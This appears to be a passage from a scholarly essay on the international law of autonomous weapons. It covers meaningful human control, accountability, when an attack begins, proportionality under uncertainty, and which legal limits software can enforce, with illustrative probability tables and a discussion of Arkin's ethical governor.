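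Merel Ekelhof, another legal scholar, doubts that the second premise fits ordinary warfare. In Ekelhof's example, an F-16 pilot flies to bomb an enemy position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot has to trust the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any point. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern armed forces is spread over many people, and that lawyers should study the whole process. This is a good objection to concentrating on the person who fires the weapon. But the F-16 case differs from that of the circling weapon because somebody examined the particular target before the attack, which nobody does for the radar that the circling weapon finds.

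Some definitions are so strict that they would also rule out far older weapons. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who oppose autonomous weapons, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change there, and have a means of rapidly stopping the attack. Cook repeats the objection of defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz that armies have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone once it is thrown.

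Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, thinks autonomous weapons do not inherently violate existing law, but that existing law isn't enough. One reason is that fast automated systems can trigger one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the fall to an automated sale that took 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours and set off other trading programs, though other investigators blamed a trader in London. Cook fears a similar chain reaction between opposing weapons, and proposes meaningful human control as an additional standard.

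To give the standard content, Cook would have reviewers assess three factors together. Time runs from the moment when people can no longer abort or divert an attack to the last moment when the weapon could strike. Geography covers both the size of the area and what is in it, so a large stretch of empty desert may be better than a few city blocks. Discernment means how well the weapon can tell, and how far it must establish before striking, that a target is the right one and the circumstances are acceptable. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do well on the rest. Cook tries the test on three examples:

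| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Virtually unlimited | A few feet each, but soldiers often lay many over a wide area | Very low: a soldier, a child or a goat can set it off |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | A few minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | High: it tracks the aircraft that the crew chose |
| Planned US submarine-hunting vessel | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, presumably limited to the signatures of enemy submarines |

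The missile passes easily, but the mine probably fails unless soldiers use it only where there are no civilians and remove it afterwards. The vessel, which Cook treats as a weapon, falls in between. Its users could make it more likely to pass by having it check in regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its target profile.

Cook admits that the test leaves a large grey area and does not weight the factors, but replies that proportionality is just as hard to define and lawyers apply it anyway. A bigger problem is that discernment is a property of the machine. If engineers improve the vessel's ability to recognise submarines, it scores higher on "human control" although nobody has gained any say over what it attacks. Cook's factors are better understood as a measure of how likely the weapon is to strike something nobody foresaw. That makes them useful for applying Schuller's test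 of reasonable predictability, but they do not show that a human has a substantive say over each attack.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Another argument for human control is that the law protects no one unless someone can be held responsible for breaking it. It is unfair to punish people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent, so if nobody controls what an autonomous weapon strikes, nobody can fairly be held responsible when it destroys a bus.

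The problem is clearest in criminal law. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, explains that when people neither intended nor knew what a military AI system would do, its accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes. The commander in the valley meant to hit radars, and the programmer may never have heard of the valley. Bo was replying to Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller points out that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime either, so the accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers.

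Heller is right that the gap isn't new. Bo answers that nobody should accept the old gap as inevitable, and that the two gaps are hard to compare because human and machine errors are increasingly difficult to separate. Programmers set the parameters, workers label the training data, software proposes targets and officers act on them. Several small errors, none of them criminal, may together cause one disaster. Bo therefore wants to rethink the rules on war crimes so that they cover errors by the whole system of people and machines. Bo's argument does identify a disadvantage of machines. A court can ask a soldier what he or she believed and decide whether a mistake was honest, but it may have nobody to ask why a machine targeted a bus.

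Responsibility extends beyond criminal punishment of the person closest to the strike. Article 86(2) of the Protocol makes superiors answerable for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded that it was coming, and did not take feasible measures to stop it. *Command Responsibility* (Miller 2021) proposes this doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control, which would consist of the duties commanders already have. The fit is imperfect because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. But a commander who launches a weapon despite reports that it confuses buses with radar trucks is responsible for that decision, with or without the doctrine.

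The state can also be responsible. Under Article 91, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Activating a weapon is such an act, and a claimant generally does not have to prove that any individual had a criminal state of mind. Laura Dickinson, whose work Jensen cites, adds administrative measures within the armed forces, such as inquiries, sanctions and reforms, which also do not require the intent that criminal law does. These measures do not guarantee every victim a remedy, because there may have been no violation if the commander took every feasible precaution and the error was unforeseeable.

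These replies refute the claim that nobody would be responsible, but they also depend on some kind of control. Blaming a commander for failing to prevent a strike makes sense only if the commander could have prevented it, by recalling the weapon or leaving it on the ground. So the argument from responsibility supports a requirement that some identifiable person could have foreseen and prevented the unlawful strike. It doesn't show that this person must act shortly before the strike.

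### The freedom not to shoot

All the arguments so far treat human control as a way to get the law obeyed or to punish people who break it. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, set those purposes aside. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and still see strong reasons to object to them.

Shany and Shereshevsky argue that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. They take an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He could lawfully have shot the man but did not, partly because of the trousers. An autonomous weapon would have fired if the man fitted its target profile. Their case rests partly on compassion, but they also think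 it matters that a soldier can hold fire for any reason, even a whim, and that the person targeted can hope for this. They fear that weapons without this freedom would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

They look for a legal basis in the Martens clause and in human rights law. The Martens clause is more than a century old and now appears in Article 1(2) of the Protocol. In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". On human rights law, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, concluded in 2019 that states should not put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless those states have established that the weapons' use conforms with the right to life.

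Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that neither basis is firm. The Committee raised difficult questions about these weapons without answering them. When the ICRC used general principles in 2009 to argue that soldiers must sometimes capture an enemy they could lawfully kill, important states and commentators rejected the idea. A loose reading of "humanity" could also encourage governments to read "military necessity" just as loosely. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer that states write a new rule. They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering from using such a weapon might outweigh their objection.

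Heller also objects that anyone who argues from compassion must count the soldiers who deliberately kill civilians as well as those who show mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky can reply that they value the choice itself, not its average result. But they describe IHL as a pragmatic body of law that aims to reduce harm, and it is hard to see why such a law should require a choice that might save nobody.

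Those who fear unlimited force also overlook that users can restrain a weapon before activating it, through the target profile they choose. The commander in the valley chose to attack radars and to leave trucks and barracks alone. Programmers might also tell a weapon to spare certain lawful targets. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan it. Their argument is most persuasive for weapons that attack people at close range, where a soldier would have seen the man with the trousers. It is less persuasive for artillery, since a crew firing over a hill would not have seen him, and for defenses against incoming missiles, which nobody needs the freedom to spare.

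### What states agreed in 2019

In 2019 a group of government experts meeting under the CCW affirmed eleven guiding principles by consensus. Principle (c) is that human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, depending on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Principle (d) requires accountability, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

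The principles are not binding, and states can agree to them while holding very different views. An ICRC lawyer can cite the human chain of command, while Jensen can point out that interaction "at various stages" may mean careful design and testing. The experts' report of the same year went a little further, calling human judgement "essential" to ensuring compliance, a point the ICRC emphasises. But it left open whether a person must judge each target or only the decision to use the weapon.

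States disagree about whether the law requires human control. According to Jensen, Greece and Germany hold that IHL requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom says direct human involvement in every detailed action may not be practical or desirable, and would establish control through many safeguards from development to use. In October 2022, 70 states told the UN General Assembly that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". They did not specify how much was appropriate, and this was still under negotiation in 2026.

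### What follows for programming and tethers

The ICRC reads the law as requiring programmed limits, including a limit on the number of strikes, but does not consider them sufficient, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. A fuse that recognises certain objects or a timer that switches the weapon off does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. If a design does not allow this, it says the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it. The ICRC therefore treats a tether as the normal requirement, but not an absolute one.

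On Jensen's reading, the law requires neither programming nor a tether for its own sake. Software could in time go beyond enforcing limits and carry out the legal analysis for each target. A tether would be one way to supply evidence that the weapon's own sensors had missed. Jensen would have no reason to insist on one if the weapon could gather that evidence itself, or if waiting for an operator led to more civilian deaths.

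Under Cook's test, a tighter tether can make up for looser programmed limits, and vice versa. The tether shortens the time a weapon is out of human control, while programmed limits restrict where it can operate and what it can target. The submarine-hunting vessel might pass with frequent contact and a wide patrol area, or with rare contact and a small area.

Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control more narrowly, as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. No programmed limit can meet this definition, however well it works, so every weapon that could kill people would need a tether. The operator would also need to see enough of the target to recognize a reason to refuse, and the word "warship" on a screen would not be enough.

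## What does it mean to control an attack when the weapon picks the moment and the target?

An officer who orders artillery fire on a bridge chooses the target, the place and the moment, and can judge whether that strike is lawful. The commander who sends the circling weapon into the valley chooses only a target profile, an area and a period. The commander exercises legal control by setting the conditions for a strike in advance, and can judge only whether every strike those conditions allow would be lawful, because no one knows yet which radar the weapon will hit or when.

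The difference depends more on how people use a weapon than on its electronics. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the CCW talks, treats a missile much like a "dumb" weapon if its operator has already picked the battery it homes in on. A commander might instead lay anti-tank mines across a mountain pass in case tanks come, or switch on a system that will shoot down any rockets fired later. The commander knows of no particular target at activation, but the United States thinks this use can be lawful too.

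Most of the rules the commander must apply are about attacks, but the Protocol's definition of an attack does not specify when one begins or ends. This seldom matters for a shell that lands within a minute, but when a weapon searches for hours, it affects which facts the commander must weigh and for how long.

### When the attack begins

Boulanin and colleagues list several points at which an attack might start: when people set the targeting parameters, when they activate the weapon, or when it reaches its area and starts searching. They suggest two ways to choose among these. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, but this gives no single answer. A mine might endanger villagers from the day soldiers lay it, or only when a cart approaches. The other is to look for the specific act that triggers the attack.

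The ICRC counts each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, which "commences from the moment of activation by a human". Several strikes at once on the same object count as one attack. If a weapon activated at noon destroys six radars one after another, it therefore carries out six attacks, all of which began at noon. Oddly, nobody could have said at noon how many attacks had begun. But this reading explains why the ICRC wants the commander to judge every possible strike before activation, since each one belongs to an attack that the commander is about to start.

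One of the ICRC's reasons is that humans must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because the weapon needs no human afterwards. This argument relies on the premise Jensen disputes. It also leaves out supervised weapons, whose operators can reassess during the flight, as the ICRC itself wants. The ICRC's other reason, an analogy with landmines, is better.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, regulates mines and booby traps. Article 3(8) repeats much of the Additional Protocol's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it prohibits "indiscriminate use", which it defines as certain kinds of "placement". Article 3(11) requires soldiers to warn civilians of the emplacement of mines that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. When soldiers lay a mine, they must therefore follow rules modelled on those for attacks, even though the mine may explode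 months later under a vehicle they never saw. Boulanin and colleagues think activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to laying a mine. They allow for one possible exception, a weapon that someone activates far from its search area and that starts searching only when it gets there.

The analogy shows that states have been willing to apply such rules to the last human act before the violence, but it does not prove that laying a mine is an attack. The negotiators may have written "use" because they considered laying a mine equivalent to an attack, or because they doubted that a buried mine was an attack and wanted a rule to cover it anyway. The same Protocol also requires fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines remain live, so the negotiators did not treat a careful decision on the day of laying as enough.

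The United States also compares autonomous weapons with mines, but draws a different conclusion. It reasons that because soldiers can lawfully lay anti-tank mines without intending to destroy any specific tank, the user of an autonomous weapon need not have a specific target in mind either. It also argues that the rules apply to attacks, not to activation as such, and that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all".

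The law would still bind the commander before the strike. As Bruun and colleagues point out, IHL obligations apply before an attack begins, and the duties of those who plan one necessarily do. The starting point matters more for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. If the attack begins at noon, it is under way when refugees enter the valley at half past twelve, and a commander who learns of them must do everything feasible to stop it. If it begins only when the weapon dives, there is hardly any time to suspend it. The commander would still owe "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, but that duty is much less definite.

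Even if an attack starts early, it remains unsettled whether a person must be the one to stop it. Some states infer from the duty to cancel an attack that a person must supervise the weapon, but Germany has argued that the weapon may lawfully deactivate itself if necessary.

It is just as unclear when an attack ends. An operator might pause the weapon over the valley and give it a new target profile. Boulanin and colleagues note that this could be the same attack resumed or a new one. A new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, but a resumed one may not.

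### One attack or many

Bruun and colleagues report that some legal experts at a 2022 workshop in Stockholm held that "every shot is an attack". The United States says that a single firing may be only part of an attack. Both sides need some limit on what counts as one attack. *Target profiles* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, proposes to build the debate around concrete questions about boundaries. Bruun and colleagues cite the group for the point that an attack without boundaries would undermine the structure of the law.

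The choice affects proportionality, because it determines which harm the commander weighs against which advantage. Destroying one radar may achieve little if its neighbours cover the gap, while destroying all of them may let aircraft through. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that commanders should assess the advantage from the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for a finite, concerted operation. If a force sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system, it may judge each strike by its contribution to disabling the system. But if the weapon hits unrelated targets as they appear, the commander must find enough advantage in each strike by itself.

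The ICRC requires every possible strike to be proportionate, so the commander cannot average the harm across them. The United States would have the commander ask whether the risk to civilians "from the activation of the weapon" is excessive. In a hypothetical example, a radar is moving about a valley and is equally likely to stop at any of 20 places. Nobody is near 19 of them, but 40 people are queuing at a well beside the other. On average, a strike would endanger 40/20 = 2 people. If destroying the radar justifies a risk to two people but not to 40, the American test, as worded, could permit the launch. The ICRC's rule would forbid it, because one of the 20 possible strikes would be disproportionate.

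In practice the two might often agree. The United States also requires feasible precautions even when the expected harm is not excessive, and the obvious one is to keep the weapon away from the well. The two would still disagree if the weapon could not follow such a precise boundary, or if the commander knew that there was a well but not where. The word "expected" in the proportionality rule gives the American approach some support, since a pilot who bombs a bridge can't be certain that no bus will cross it either. But an average of two matches none of the possible outcomes, and the commander has already foreseen that forty people could be in danger.

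What counts as one attack also affects what the commander must cancel. Suppose the commander learns about the queue after activation. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must do everything feasible to prevent the one beside the well, but may let the rest of the search continue. If the whole deployment is one attack, the commander must call it off only if the total expected harm has become excessive. The duty would then weaken as the deployment grows, because a larger operation is expected to bring more military advantage to weigh against the harm to the people at the well.

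### One radar or any radar

Under Article 51(4)(a), an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at "a specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken this phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. The commander in the valley has identified only a type of object. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts at the Stockholm workshop thought "specific" could cover a class of objectives, such as tanks. Others pointed to Article 51(5)(a), which forbids attackers to bombard several clearly separate objectives in a town as if they were one.

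Article 51(5)(a) seems a weak basis for requiring a single object. It covers an attacker who finds three military buildings in a town and shells everything between them. A weapon that recognises each radar separately does not do this, even if it attacks three in one flight. The rule is a better objection to some states' practice of presuming that everyone and everything inside an area of heavy fighting is a target.

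The experts also disagreed about whether the user must foresee only what the weapon will strike, or also when and where. The United States accepts some uncertainty about time and place if the weapon keeps to its target profile and to an area fixed in advance. The ICRC would limit users to types of target whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. The commander would then not need to know which particular radar the weapon will find, because every object that could trigger it would be lawful to attack.

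Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the commander can complete only part of the verification before launch, such as deciding what the target profile should contain. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. According to Sari, this duty applies to the particular object and continues until someone or something has identified it. Knowing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

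Sari supports this reading with the drafting history, military manuals and judgments on the wars in the former Yugoslavia. In *Strugar*, the judges considered whether the possible presence of enemy forces could justify shelling Dubrovnik's Old Town. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. Such cases are good authority against inferring an object's status from its neighbourhood, but they apply less directly to a weapon that examines each object before it fires, because the gunners at Dubrovnik had no such weapon.

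If Sari is right, the commander cannot complete the proportionality assessment at noon either, because it requires a verified target. A person or the weapon must finish both tasks during the flight. If the weapon does so by matching a signal to its profile, it carries out part of a legal duty that the ICRC reserves for people. If only a person may do so, the commander needs a link to the weapon, and could then usually cancel the attack when the law required it. The ICRC could reply that the duty extends only to what is feasible, and that the commander can meet it by choosing conditions in which only a lawful target could match the profile. That is plausible for a missile flying towards a warship at sea, but much less so for a weapon whose profile also fits lorries.

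The wording has become important in the CCW talks, where the draft text of June 2026 does not count a weapon as autonomous if the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Sari takes the quoted phrase to mean concrete objects, not a category. On that reading, the four radars of a known battery would be a group, but "any radar in the valley" would not.

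### Why area and duration matter

A commander who cannot choose the target can still choose how large an area the weapon searches and for how long. Suppose, for illustration, that civilian vehicles matching the target profile appear at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. The average number of these vehicles the weapon encounters is this rate multiplied by the area and the time. If the vehicles appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance of encountering at least one is 1 − e^(−average).

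| | Wide search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 square kilometres | 4 square kilometres |
| Duration | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Average number of civilian vehicles met | 0.01 × 100 × 2 = 2 | 0.01 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.01 |
| Chance of meeting at least one | About 86% | About 1% |

The wide search would clearly be indiscriminate by the ICRC's test, because the commander should expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. The narrow one is harder to judge. A 1% chance still makes an unlawful strike possible, and the ICRC wants "any and all possible strikes" to comply, though it also limits the inquiry to what is reasonably foreseeable. IHL does not require certainty and sets no maximum failure rate. But Bruun and colleagues cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which commanders should seek more information even if they have only slight doubt about a target, so the commander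 should have someone check the road if that would settle the matter.

Shrinking the search does not by itself make the weapon more discriminating. Suppose enemy vehicles appear at 0.05 per square kilometre per hour throughout the district. The wide search then meets 10 of them on average and the narrow one 0.05, so five out of every six matches are enemy vehicles in both cases. If the weapon carries one warhead and uses it on the first match, any strike is equally likely to hit a civilian vehicle in either search. The narrow search is safer for civilians only because it is less likely to end in a strike.

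The commander can do much more by choosing the right four square kilometres. If scouts report a column on a particular road, enemy vehicles might appear there at a rate of 5 per square kilometre per hour. If the civilian rate stays at 0.01, the narrow search would meet an average of five enemy vehicles and 0.01 civilian ones. A small area and a short period let the commander rely on specific, recent knowledge of a place, which nobody is likely to have for 100 square kilometres over two hours.

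That knowledge has to include what might change. If shelling starts and families flee, civilian traffic could rise a hundredfold to 1 per square kilometre per hour, and even the narrow search would meet one civilian vehicle on average. Families also tend to leave together, so one search might meet ten cars while many others meet none. A shorter search leaves less time for such a change after the commander's last check. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states in the CCW talks generally accept that the commander must make the legal assessment closer to the use of force when the surroundings are less predictable.

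The commander must understand both the weapon and the place where it will be used. The Stockholm experts thought that users should know what could trigger the weapon, how its surroundings affect it, how and when they can intervene, and how it might fail. Several, though, thought it unrealistic to demand deep knowledge of its programming.

A 2017 briefing from the Geneva Academy, a law institute, calls for limits in space and time on every attack so that people can notice when circumstances change and adjust in time. These limits achieve little if nobody checks for changes between attacks. If nobody looks at the road again between searches, two hundred narrow searches would meet two civilian vehicles on average, just as the wide search does.

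## Which legal limits can be programmed into a weapon?

Software can enforce some of the conditions that a commander sets for a strike. For example, it can keep a weapon inside a boundary because it can measure the weapon's position. But it cannot measure whether a farm worker's death would be excessive, so designers who want software to follow a rule that depends on such a judgment have to replace the rule with something measurable. How well the software follows the original rule then depends largely on how closely the substitute matches it.

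### Controls on the weapon and on its surroundings

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm institute and the Red Cross, divides the means of control into three types. Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict what it may strike, where, for how long and with what effects. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene, which is the purpose of a tether.

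At a workshop in June 2019, experts tested combinations of these controls on fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. No combination suited every mission. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most uses will need all three types, and that where one is weak, the others have to be stricter. For instance, if the enemy may jam the radio link, the commander must rely more on a narrow choice of targets and on a weapon that shuts itself down.

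A force can control the environment by declaring and enforcing a zone closed to civilian ships or aircraft. On land, it can put up barriers and warning signs or broadcast warnings. Armed forces already do this around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences. These measures work best where the force holds the ground. An army can't fence off a valley behind enemy lines, where a radar-hunting weapon would be most useful. Closing a zone also doesn't change the status of anyone who enters it. A fishing boat that strays in is still civilian, and the user must still judge whether an attack there would be lawful.

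### What each programmed limit can do

Restricting a weapon to certain types of target serves the principle of distinction. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and course, a combination that a merchant ship is unlikely to match. Its harder cases are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying temporarily, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The bridge is a military objective because the enemy plans to cross it, and no sensor can detect that plan, though software may recognise the bridge itself very well.

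A confidence threshold sets how closely an object must match the target profile before the weapon may strike. It helps meet the duty to verify targets, and it lets software apply the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, because the weapon does not fire when the score is below the threshold. But the score measures only resemblance, so a 99% match to a certain make of truck does not establish who is inside.

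Limits on area and duration help a commander comply with the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty of precaution, because they confine the weapon to a place and period that the commander has assessed. They don't enable the weapon to detect a change within that place and period. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an older US Defense Department directive, under which a weapon had to complete its engagements in the time its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to stop, which requires only a timer, or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing, which requires a tether.

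A cap on the number of strikes limits how much harm one mistaken activation can do, especially if the warhead is small. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions over an area, already contains a similar numerical limit. The ICRC points out that a weapon can fall outside the ban if it has fewer than ten submunitions and meets further conditions, including that each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. A cap serves proportionality only indirectly, because it limits the total harm while the law applies to each attack, and a weapon limited to one strike could still hit a civilian bus.

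Exclusion lists name objects and areas that the weapon must not strike, such as hospitals, schools and streets where civilians are likely to be. They help armies respect the special protection of medical and cultural sites and meet the duty of precaution. Software is well suited to applying these lists because it can do so without understanding why a building is on them. But a list depends on the accuracy of the map used to make it, and will not include a clinic that moved into a warehouse last week. It can also be stricter than the law. A hospital may lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, but a listed hospital stays off limits until somebody edits the list. An army can accept that restriction because the law permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them.

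Self-deactivation turns the weapon off, or sends it home, when it leaves its assigned area, reaches its time limit or malfunctions. This helps satisfy the rule against weapons whose effects the user cannot limit. It ends the danger but doesn't make earlier strikes lawful.

### One program in two places

How well a confidence threshold works depends on what is in the area. As a hypothetical example, suppose a program flags 90% of the military vehicles it examines and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones.

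| | Busy district | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 10 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 990 | 10 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 0.90 × 10 = 9 | 0.90 × 100 = 90 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 9 ÷ 18.9, about 48% | 90 ÷ 90.1, about 99.9% |

In the busy district, a weapon that struck every flagged vehicle would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones. The commander should expect this, so the attack would be indiscriminate. On the front line, the same program would flag a civilian vehicle in only about one operation in ten. Using it there could be lawful if the strikes also met the rules on proportionality and precautions.

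A program that flags 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones will flag more civilian vehicles than military ones once there are more than 90 civilian vehicles for each military one. Nobody can tell from those two rates alone whether an attack would be lawful. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers similarly argue in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* that a weapon that is very poor at telling military objects from civilian ones isn't necessarily indiscriminate if it operates underwater, where there is little for it to confuse.

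Designers could raise the threshold for flagging a vehicle. If the program then flagged 60% of military vehicles and 0.1% of civilian ones, it would flag six military vehicles and about one civilian vehicle in the busy district. Roughly one strike in seven would still hit a civilian vehicle, and four of the ten military vehicles would escape. Clearing the area would achieve more. If the force could get all but ten civilian vehicles out of the district, the original program would flag nine military vehicles and an average of 0.1 civilian ones.

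The 1% error rate depends on conditions and may rise at night, in snow, or when families flee in old army trucks. The ICRC expects users to know how the time of day, the weather and enemy deception affect the weapon's sensors, because an error rate measured in good conditions can understate the rate in bad ones.

### Standards that fit a number

Schuller argued in 2019 that, for the foreseeable future, AI can work towards a legal standard only if people can express it as a numerical goal. "Do not kill more than five civilians" meets this condition if the weapon can tell who is a civilian, but "Do the right thing" does not. People can sometimes substitute a number for a goal like the second, but the number may improve without bringing the goal any closer. In Schuller's example, YouTube can easily count clicks. If it wanted its search engine to show people what they "should" see, it might try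 to reduce the number of searches for racist slogans, but that number could fall while the racism remained.

One of the article's two imaginary weapons is an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines. It uses signals, sounds and movements to calculate a percentage certainty that a contact is an enemy submarine, and attacks only above a threshold that people have set. Fixed rules can also stop an attack if the target is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel. Schuller thinks such a weapon could meet the principle of distinction, because whether a contact is an enemy submarine is a question of fact and few civilians travel at that depth.

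The other weapon is "Surrender Bot", a robot that enters enemy-held buildings ahead of the soldiers and learns to use a laser to make the defenders give up. Sometimes it kills their leader first, or deliberately wounds one of them so that the screams persuade the rest. Fixed rules stop it from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded. The ban on unnecessary suffering is harder to program, because every attack causes suffering and there is no agreed scale for how much a victory requires. Schuller notes that lawyers can argue for hours over whether a soldier may twist a bayonet after the first thrust.

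Surrender Bot's designers would have to prohibit each cruel act specifically, because a machine has no sense of decency to stop it from committing one they forgot. They could instead allow it only to kill instantly or to wait. Schuller objects that such a predictable robot would be little more useful than older weapons, and less likely to win with few deaths.

The contrast is a good one, but numbers are only part of the reason for it. The submarine hunter also operates in an easy environment. A version that hunted vehicles in the busy district would produce percentages just as readily, but could be wrong half the time. Surrender Bot's rule against attacking the wounded works only if the robot can recognise them. A numerical goal makes a task possible for software, but it doesn't ensure that the software performs the task well or that the number reflects what the law requires.

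Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the Stockton Center, argues that lawyers and engineers must build the legal requirements into an autonomous weapon from the beginning, so each profession has to learn the basics of the other's work. But Letendre, who was dean of the faculty at the US Air Force Academy, also holds, like the ICRC, that people must assess and apply the laws of war. On that view, programmed limits only help a commander comply with those laws.

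### Proportionality, surrender and civilians who fight

Schuller writes that most military leaders would agree they may not bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof. He also thinks a policy against every attack that might kill a single civilian would guarantee defeat. People disagree about where the line is between these extremes. The law has worked without a precise line because it left the decision to commanders, whom others rarely second-guessed.

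A cap of five civilian deaths cannot replace that decision. Five deaths might be acceptable if the strike destroys a headquarters and ends a battle, but would be grossly excessive for one supply truck. The cap keeps the weapon within the law only if it is low enough for the least valuable target the weapon may strike. A commander could achieve this by allowing one kind of target in one operation and deciding beforehand how much harm its destruction would justify, so that the software only has to count.

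It may also leave out indirect harm. The ICRC includes such harm in the proportionality assessment when it is foreseeable, so a strike that cuts off a hospital's electricity may be disproportionate even if no civilian is near the explosion. The military advantage can also change. Destroying a radar that guards an airfield may lose most of its value within an hour if the aircraft leave.

The rule on surrender is clear, but the signs of it vary. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands, but an unconscious soldier gives no signal, and the ICRC mentions wounded soldiers who gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get treatment. Software may classify that movement as an advance. The ICRC thinks that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognise such people, for example in swarms, might violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no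 survivors. Programmers could have the weapon spare anybody lying still, but it would then also spare snipers who lie still.

To identify civilians who temporarily take part in fighting, software would have to judge their purpose as well as their behaviour. A man digging beside a road may be clearing a drain or burying a bomb. If he is burying a bomb, the software would also have to detect when he had stopped taking part. A rule to hold fire in case of doubt is easy to write, but a weapon that followed it properly would hardly ever attack such a person.

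So programmers cannot write these three rules as code, but they can write stricter ones that require fewer hard judgements. A weapon that attacks only equipment seldom has to recognise a surrender, although a tank crew can surrender too. A weapon that operates only where there are no civilians seldom raises a question of proportionality. The ICRC wants states to make both restrictions binding. These restrictions make the weapons less useful to militaries, since many enemies fight on foot and in towns.

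### Software that applies the law

Some researchers have tried to put the legal rules themselves into software. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that the first such program is generally credited to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech. Their "ethical governor" of 2009 was a separate module that checked each attack proposed by the rest of the system against a list of prohibitions. These came from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire. If no prohibition applied, the module searched for the way of attacking most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.

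Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found an attack that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the team's table of hypothetical values permitted a little civilian harm for a target of that importance.

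The simulation showed that a program can apply such rules consistently once people have supplied the facts and the values, but not that the rules were the right ones. The law protects cultural property from attack but doesn't forbid every attack near it. The team had replaced this rule with a measurement of distance. What happened to the taxi passengers depended on a table in which people had already decided what was proportionate.

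The governor also depended on sensors to identify targets, and the team assumed that they would eventually do so accurately enough. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a target has to be classified before any coded rule can be applied, and that even people find it extremely hard to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniforms. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the governor. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

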